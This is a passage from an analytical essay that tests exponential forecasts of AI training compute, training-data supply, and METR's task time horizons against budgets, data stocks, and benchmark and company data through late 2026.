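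Construction times matter for data centers as well. According to Epoch AI, xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, but clusters of that size typically take one to two years, and Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five. If a developer waits for one site to open before starting another ten times as large, two-year projects allow 3.2-fold growth a year and four-year projects only 1.8-fold. Developers can order the next site early, but they have to commit money before they know how well the last model did.

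### Who pays for the next run

Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and its cost grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | Cost of the largest run |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 3 | $16 billion |
| 5 | $98 billion |
| 6 | $244 billion |
| 8 | $1.5 trillion |
| 10 | $9.5 trillion |
| 13 | $149 trillion |

The largest companies could afford the five-year figure of about $100 billion. By year 8, one run would cost more than the industry now invests in a year, and by year 13 it would cost more than the world economy produces in a year. Doubling the available money would delay each date by only nine months. The growth rate is therefore believable for a five-year plan but not for a ten-year one.

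Actual spending has grown even faster than in this example. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. The spending includes experiments and running models for customers, as well as training. If it keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach $1 trillion a year around the end of 2028. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

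When budgets stop growing, training compute grows only as fast as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. If budgets grow 2.5-fold a year, compute grows 3.5-fold a year and takes five and a half years to increase a thousandfold. With flat budgets, the same increase takes about 20 years. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that the next scale-up comparable to that of the first six years after ChatGPT will take 20 to 25 years.

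Budgets depend on what investors expect, and shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Yet Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public that November, the largest share offering in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That would pay for two years of compute at the third-quarter rate of spending, but slightly less than one year if spending continued to quadruple. The company will therefore soon need much higher revenue or another very large source of money. A fall in share prices may take a year or more to affect training compute, since developers have already ordered the chips and sites for their next models.

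### Opposition and legal limits

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judges that growth can continue to 2030 and lists changes in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons why it might not. Neither sets a limit that anyone can calculate in advance. Nearby residents can also delay or block proposed data centers. These projects already take several years, and a lawsuit or a refused permit may matter more than the supply of chips.

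In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next large model by at least six weeks, to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, objects that no outsider knew the original date, and that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Either way, a single six-week delay has little effect on the trend. If compute is growing fourfold a year, the delay lowers the level on any later date by about 15% and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

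Amodei also asked Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next. Repeating this wait with each model could slow the growth of compute. If a developer would otherwise build one new model a year and quadruple its compute each time, adding 75 days to each cycle would reduce growth from fourfold to about 3.2-fold a year. The reduction might be smaller, because companies could install chips during the wait and use them for a larger run afterwards. UA.News reports that under Amodei's proposals a regulator could also ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December.

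### Why a correct projection of compute can still mislead

Forecasters usually project training compute because they want to know how capable AI models will become. Compute is only one cause of that. Better algorithms can reach the same performance with fewer operations, so researchers often multiply the two into "effective compute":

E = A·C,

where A is algorithmic efficiency, the number of times less compute a task needs than it did at some starting date. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured A by keeping the task fixed. They found that matching AlexNet's accuracy at classifying images took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means that efficiency doubled every 16 months.

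In those years, compute grew much faster than efficiency. Lohn and Musser compared a 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 with a 300,000-fold increase in compute. They concluded that algorithms were unlikely to fully offset a slowdown in compute, so AI would rely more on smaller and more specialized models. Their forecast for compute was right, but general-purpose models continued to improve rapidly.

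Kaplan helps explain this by attributing most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. He also says that public estimates of how much compute Claude models used have typically been too high. Several of the 2026 models under 10^26 operations were among the most capable in the world when they came out. In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10^26 operations and that future models would be much bigger (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). More than a year later, most of its newer models were still below that level.

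Outsiders had estimated training compute from prices and chip counts. In the replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov says he had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the first training of the Claude Opus 4 models, and he revises his assumptions to allow for a quarter of that. He thinks Anthropic's largest models probably did exceed 10^26, and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for the one postponed to January. From that guess, compute would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year to reach Epoch AI's 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030.

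A forecaster who leaves out A can be wrong by a large factor even with a perfect projection of C. For instance, if compute doubles and efficiency quadruples each year, compute grows 8-fold in three years, while effective compute grows 512-fold. Compute is still important despite Kaplan's figures. Anthropic's spending on it quadrupled in a year, and researchers use much of a company's compute for experiments to discover better algorithms. A shortage of chips would therefore probably slow A as well as C.

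Some algorithms also help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 10% of compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Developers who credit the whole gain to the algorithm will overestimate the gains to expect after compute stops growing. Davidson suggests testing new algorithms at the previous year's compute. He suspects the overestimate is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, but they haven't published the data needed to check.

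Training also has more than one stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and developers track its average error, or loss. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from Kaplan's data that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The companies measure loss on different text, but that doesn't affect comparisons between models from the same company. A projection of pretraining compute, or even of pretraining loss, would have missed these gains.

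The difference matters for laws that use compute to decide which models to regulate. Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point for California's law on advanced AI, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers, because the higher threshold misses some of the most capable models.

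## Apply the checks to training data

Language models learn mostly from text that people have put on the web, so larger training runs need more of that text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* when developers would be using all of it. Like Malthus, they compared a supply that grows slowly with use that grows exponentially.

### The crossing date

Each further improvement takes developers much more text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that, for small language models, the part of the loss that more text could remove fell roughly as the amount of training text to the power −0.235. Halving that part of the loss therefore takes about 19 times as much text.

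Villalobos and colleagues base their estimate of the supply on the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judge that 10–40% of this is good enough for training, and that training on the same text several times is equivalent to having two to five times as much text. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, which they expect to grow by 0–10% a year.

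For use, they fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year. If S is the effective stock today, D the largest dataset, g the growth rate of the stock and G the yearly multiplier of use, the two meet when S(1 + g)^t = D·G^t, or after

t = ln(S/D) / ln(G/(1 + g)) years.

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. If the stock of available data is 300 trillion tokens and grows 5% a year, the time t until training sets reach the size of the stock is 3.6 years, which gives late 2027.

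Villalobos and colleagues average this trend with a projection based on compute. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), and a given amount of compute goes furthest at about 20 tokens per parameter. The best dataset size for C operations is therefore

D = √(20C/6).

A run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 400 trillion tokens. The data required grows with the square root of compute, so fourfold growth in compute requires only twofold growth in data. The combined projection has a median of 2028 and an 80% range of 2026 to 2032.

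The table applies the crossing formula to other stocks and growth rates, starting from Llama 3.

| Effective stock in 2024 (trillion tokens) | Yearly growth in use | Crossing date |
|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 2.4-fold | mid-2026 |
| 300 | 2.4-fold | late 2027 |
| 1,500 | 2.4-fold | late 2029 |
| 300 | 3.7-fold | autumn 2026 |
| 300 | 1.5-fold | autumn 2032 |

A stock five times larger delays the crossing by only two years, while slower growth in use can delay it by five. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't reach. Using all of these tokens would delay the crossing by about a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy.

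Developers also reach the limit sooner if they "overtrain", which means giving a smaller model more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends so that it is cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five takes √5 times as much text, so they reach the limit about a year earlier.

Training does not use up text the way burning uses up coal, and every developer can train on the same pages. At the crossing date, developers would still have all their text but could no longer add more of the same kind.

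### Why the forecast moved by four years

An earlier version, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), forecast that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. It estimated the high-quality stock at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Training for Llama 3 alone used more tokens than that in 2024.

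Two assumptions changed between the versions. Researchers found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that models could read the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these changes made the estimated stock 10 to 25 times larger, which delays the crossing by about three to four years, and the median moved from 2024 to 2028.

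### Dataset sizes by late 2026

Elon Musk said in early 2025 that AI companies had run out of human knowledge to train on in 2024, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. But that April, Meta announced Llama 4 models trained on 30 trillion tokens, and Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion, according to Epoch AI's table. Qwen3's dataset was 2.4 times the size of Llama 3's from a year earlier.

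The published figures then stopped growing. The trend would have reached about 100 trillion tokens by June 2026. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek trained the larger version of its V4 model on 33 trillion. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on its model, gives 20 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, about 70% of it from data Nvidia had released.

Leading American companies mostly keep their dataset sizes secret, so some may have used larger ones. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger figure is probably a rough estimate.

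Besides a shortage of text, the pause may also have happened because the largest training runs didn't need more. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, for which the square-root formula gives 41 trillion tokens. Datasets of 30 to 40 trillion are therefore about what the largest runs need. But Qwen3 used about nine times as much text as the formula gives for its compute, so the formula can't explain why developers who overtrain that heavily stopped at a similar size.

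The limit is much closer for some languages. Stan (2026) writes in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content. If the same share applies to tokens, the indexed web holds about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering, less than a fifth of Qwen3's dataset.

### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much repeated text is worth. In their fitted formula, U tokens of text repeated R times after the first reading are worth

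U·(1 + 15.4·(1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

tokens of new text. Four readings are worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen are worth 10.6 times, but no number of readings is worth more than 16.4 times. Adding computer code to the training data stretched it by another factor of two.

Even that ceiling may be too high. Kim and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and found that too many passes made them worse at predicting unseen text. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, but excluded most such runs when they fitted their formula.

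Kim and colleagues then looked for better ways to use a fixed amount of text. They raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small to discourage memorizing, to 30 times its usual level. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The standard method's best loss was 3.75. Stronger weight decay would lower it to 3.43 with an infinitely large model, and averaging infinitely many such models would lower it to 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17.

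If developers could get the full gain at their own scale, it would offset about two years of 2.4-fold growth. But the largest dataset in these experiments had 1.6 billion tokens, and Qwen3's was more than 20,000 times larger. The gain is also limited, because 3.17 is already the estimate for unlimited compute.

In a mathematics experiment, eight combined models trained on 4 billion tokens scored better than one model trained on 73 billion, which Kim and colleagues call a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That probably overstates the gain, because the single model was trained without the improved settings. The average score was 35.8 with one model, 38.8 with two, 40.4 with four and 40.6 with eight, so the last doubling added only 0.2 points.

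### Text written by models

Model-written text is plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than Qwen3's entire dataset. They calculate that paying 10 million people to type eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year but cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

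The difficulty with synthetic data is its quality. A model tends to produce rare phrases and facts less often than people do, so a second model trained on its output has even fewer examples of them to learn from. After several rounds the text becomes uniform and unrealistic, which researchers call model collapse. O'Brien reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be strange if the best method were to generate "a quadrillion tokens of synthetic data and feed that back in".

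Mixing generated text with the original seems to prevent collapse. Kim and colleagues had a model generate text, mixed it with the 200 million real tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model did better than the one that generated the text, and it matched the loss of 3.43 that stronger weight decay alone would reach only at infinite model size. Generated text of this kind can help a model learn more from what people wrote, but it can't supply facts they never wrote down, because the process adds no new information.

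Developers seem to be selective about generated text. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced automatic text out of its web data, according to The Decoder. To fill particular gaps, NVIDIA added 212 billion tokens, including synthetic legal text, to Nemotron 3 Ultra's base of 10 trillion, an increase of only 2%.

### Tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a programming or mathematics problem, lets it try many times, and rewards the attempts that pass an automatic check. The model therefore produces its own training data and needs no finished text to imitate. The check removes most of the errors that would otherwise build up.

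In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all of the improvement came from training after the text-prediction stage. If that is right, OpenAI kept improving its best models without a larger dataset of human text.

This method also has diminishing returns on any fixed set of tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the variance of its rewards is p(1 − p). Many training methods use the differences between attempts at the same task, so the model learns most when p is one half and nothing when it always succeeds or always fails. Raising p from 50% to 99% reduces the variance by a factor of about 25, so developers must keep supplying harder tasks. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025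 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over a year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise.

Text still matters, because reinforcement learning works better on a model that already predicts well. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, presents evidence that more training on code beforehand improves the results of reinforcement learning. During that earlier stage, the loss fell in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, so each equal improvement took more training than the one before.

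Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that today's substitutes all draw on human work, which contains no examples above human level. That seems right for expert demonstrations and for tasks in which a model rebuilds software that people wrote. It is less convincing where a computer can check answers that no person has found. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself.

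### Whether the limit was real

The supply of human-written text is limited, and use growing 2.4-fold a year would soon reach that limit. But developers don't appear to have reached it by late 2026. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are about a third of the roughly 100 trillion that would remain after filtering the indexed web, and about an eighth of the effective stock. The forecast's median date is still more than a year away, although the published datasets have grown much more slowly than it assumed.

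There is little sign that a shortage of text has slowed progress overall. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a new high on its index of model capabilities in September 2026, long after the published datasets stopped growing. A shortage may still have made progress more expensive. Investors now value Snorkel AI, which sells training data built around experts' knowledge, at more than $3.5 billion, according to *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that repeats the 2026–2032 forecast.

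As with Malthus and fertilizer, the weak point was the assumption that nothing would replace the scarce input. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, told Fortune (2024) that without enough data "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore", and that scaling had probably been the most important way of improving them. Developers found other ways to improve models. But the forecasters had allowed for that possibility more clearly than Malthus did. In 2022 they called their assumptions "unrealistic" and gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. In 2024 they expected synthetic data and better methods to overcome the shortage.

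Developers could still reach the limit if they start enlarging their datasets again. From 36 trillion tokens in December 2026, datasets would reach the effective stock in about August 2029 if they grew 2.4-fold a year, or in early 2033 if they grew 1.5-fold a year.

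## Apply the checks to AI capabilities

Operations and tokens are easy to count, but a model's abilities have no obvious unit. The best-known substitute comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. That length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

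*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each model six times on every task.

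Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits each model with a logistic curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, P is one half. Success at 80% means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/b).

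If b is 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours and a 99% horizon of about 24 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This reply addresses the trend, but someone who wants to give work to a model still needs to know its horizon at a higher success rate.

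A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually finish several times faster. The even odds of success apply to such tasks as a group, and the odds on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

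### The record since 2019

In the original study, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling time under each version, with 95% intervals where METR reports them.

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
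|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

In the first row, both columns use the old estimates for the earliest models. In the second row, the new version shortened the doubling time by a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. It lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 models by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The choice of starting year changes the doubling time even more. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of 3.6-fold a year, 131 days means 6.9-fold, and 89 days means 17-fold.

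The horizons of individual models are also uncertain. The last row of the next table comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the others come from METR's release of version 1.1.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
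| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had few tasks the model could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, counts 19 software tasks in the set that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Because such a test has a ceiling, the measured horizons might have flattened into an S-curve if METR had kept the same tasks, even while the models kept improving.

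METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The news site The Information reported from the update that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

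Progress has so far been faster than two forecasts from early 2026 predicted. The METR researcher expected agents to still fail about half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, but called that no longer very plausible after seeing Opus 4.6. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. This reasoning applies the second check, because a developer can't keep raising the share of its budget that goes to one method. The slowdown had not arrived by November, but the forecast extends through 2027.

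From a 40-hour week in November 2026, the horizon would have to grow 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings, to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. It would do so in July 2028 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if the doubling time returned to seven months. METR may have trouble confirming either date, because having four people attempt each of 30 month-long tasks would take ten years of skilled work. Even in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

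### A logistic curve with its inflection in the past

METR rejected a logistic trend because it saw no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in early data can move such a curve's ceiling enormously, as they did with the American censuses. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputes the first reason. It fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

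The early inflection depends partly on the loss function. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon, which they seem to have measured in minutes. A 10% error is about 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, but only half a minute for GPT-4, which METR then put at 5.4 minutes. Once squared, the first error counts about 1,000 times as much. The fitted curve's typical error is about five minutes, so the curve could put GPT-4's horizon near zero and be no further off than usual. The 2025 models therefore determine nearly all of the curve, even though the data include the six years of growth before them.

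The results for those latest models gave some support for a slowdown. METR's original estimates rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months later, slightly less than one doubling. But the interval for the second model ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so the apparent slowdown could easily have been measurement error.

The models released just before and just after the inflection, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The ceiling is twice the level at the inflection, so it must be around 200 minutes. In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval wide enough to include the ceiling. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, with a lower bound of five hours. METR measured it on the newer tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling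 by the same percentage would bring it only to about five hours. By November 2026 the best reported horizon was roughly twelve times the original ceiling.

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which treats progress as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which learns to predict text. The other is reasoning, in which developers train a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced it in September 2024. The horizon is then

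h = γ₁·B·(1 + γ₂·R),

where B and R are logistic curves for base and reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The fit put the inflection of B in November 2024 and that of R in June 2026. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning took off as the base models were levelling out.

The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar predictions until about July 2026, when METR's seven-month doubling would have brought the horizon to six or seven hours. After its inflection, the reasoning term could at most roughly double the total, to about 13 hours. Mythos Preview had passed 13 hours by May, and a 40-hour horizon is about three times as long.

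The paper also proves a theorem about a simpler version, in which ability is the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, all k curves grow exponentially, and their growth rates add up to k times the rate of one curve. Each time a curve passes its inflection, ability's growth rate falls by the rate of one curve. If three curves each grow at a continuous rate of 100% a year, ability at first doubles in 2.8 months, then in 4.2, then in 8.3, and then levels off.

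This theorem does not describe the record well. The growth rate of a single logistic curve falls from the start, so the growth rate of a product of such curves can only fall, but METR's horizons have grown faster since 2023 than before. The two-part model can produce an acceleration because the 1 in its bracket lets reasoning contribute little at first and then a lot. The theorem leaves that term out. The theorem also fixes the number of technologies in advance, but growth can continue if new ones keep arriving, as successive aircraft engines did for a while.

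The explanation may have been better than the forecast. OpenAI has since published the error of its base models in predicting text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell a great deal by GPT-6.2. If the figures are right, base models stalled while reasoning improved, as Ge and colleagues thought, and then a second wave of progress in base models began. The figures are not conclusive, because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, as it admits, and a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

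Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They said they were not offering a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They showed that curves passing close to the same 15 points could imply very different futures, and they were right that it was impossible to tell from the data alone which curve was correct. But anyone who expected a plateau in 2026 because of their ceiling was soon wrong.

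### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

An exponential trend in time horizons is a trend in ability only if difficulty for AI rises regularly with task length. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with human time from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

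To test this, they fitted their models to some groups of tasks and predicted the results on others. Their models predicted better than one with METR's assumption on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, including GPT-4. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, so most of that tenfold rise was within the flat stretch.

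Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled result looked almost identical to METR's chart. METR's line may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. The labels matter more for projections, because nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks that take people weeks or months. If there is another flat stretch in that range, a small improvement in ability would lengthen horizons sharply, while a steep stretch would make continued improvement look like a plateau.

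The human times are uncertain as well. In 29% of cases, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

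If the human time for every task is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the line on a logarithmic plot shifts without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data cannot rule this out.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons moves any projected date by only about four months.

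Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues more broadly that test scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so they cannot show whether progress is speeding up. Changing the scale can make any steadily rising curve straighten, steepen or flatten. This objection is serious for indexes whose points have no independent meaning. It is weaker for time horizons, because a forecast that models will complete month-long tasks by 2028 makes sense even if equal increases in time horizon don't represent equal gains in capability.

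### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much paid work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists further differences that METR had acknowledged. The tasks involve no other people or agents, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, and adds that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. The choice of people mainly affects the level of the horizons, as ErnestScribbler's results suggest, but the choice of tasks could also affect the trend if models improve faster on tidy tasks than on untidy ones.

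METR's November update tested this by including tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays these findings from MIT Technology Review and connects them to reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. A first round of results can't give a growth rate, so these results show a gap but not whether it is closing.

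In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark with data from OpenAI and Google on how often agents complete real tasks in the companies' own work. Naam estimated each model's benchmark horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, were more than 110 times too high for both companies. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

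OpenAI's own numbers look less dismal. *Research acceleration* gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own in March and October 2026. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's formula to these shares, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range of lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
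| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This fit is crude because it uses two points per month, but its 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. As Naam says, the 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. Much of the apparent lack of growth therefore comes from Naam's choice of 80%. At 50%, OpenAI's internal horizon is about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra. That gap equals a little over four doublings, or 21 months at the internal rate.

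Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor guide to time horizons. This probably explains little, since a 40-hour horizon at 50% success implies about 10 hours at 80% if b is 1, which is still 50 times OpenAI's figure. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam's comparison can't settle that because Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, which he criticizes.

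The third objection, that some of the tasks are impossible, seems the most important. Suppose that agents can't complete 15% of a company's tasks, whatever their length, for example because they lack access to some system. To succeed on 80% overall, they must succeed on 94% of the rest. With b at 1, this makes the 80% horizon a quarter as long but shortens the 50% horizon by only 30%. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon drops to zero, however good the model is. OpenAI's figures vary greatly by type of work, from 79% success at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Managers still need somebody to do the tasks that agents can't, so Naam is right about how useful agents are now. But an 80% horizon that stays flat for this reason is poor evidence that the models have stopped improving.

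### Whether progress has sped up

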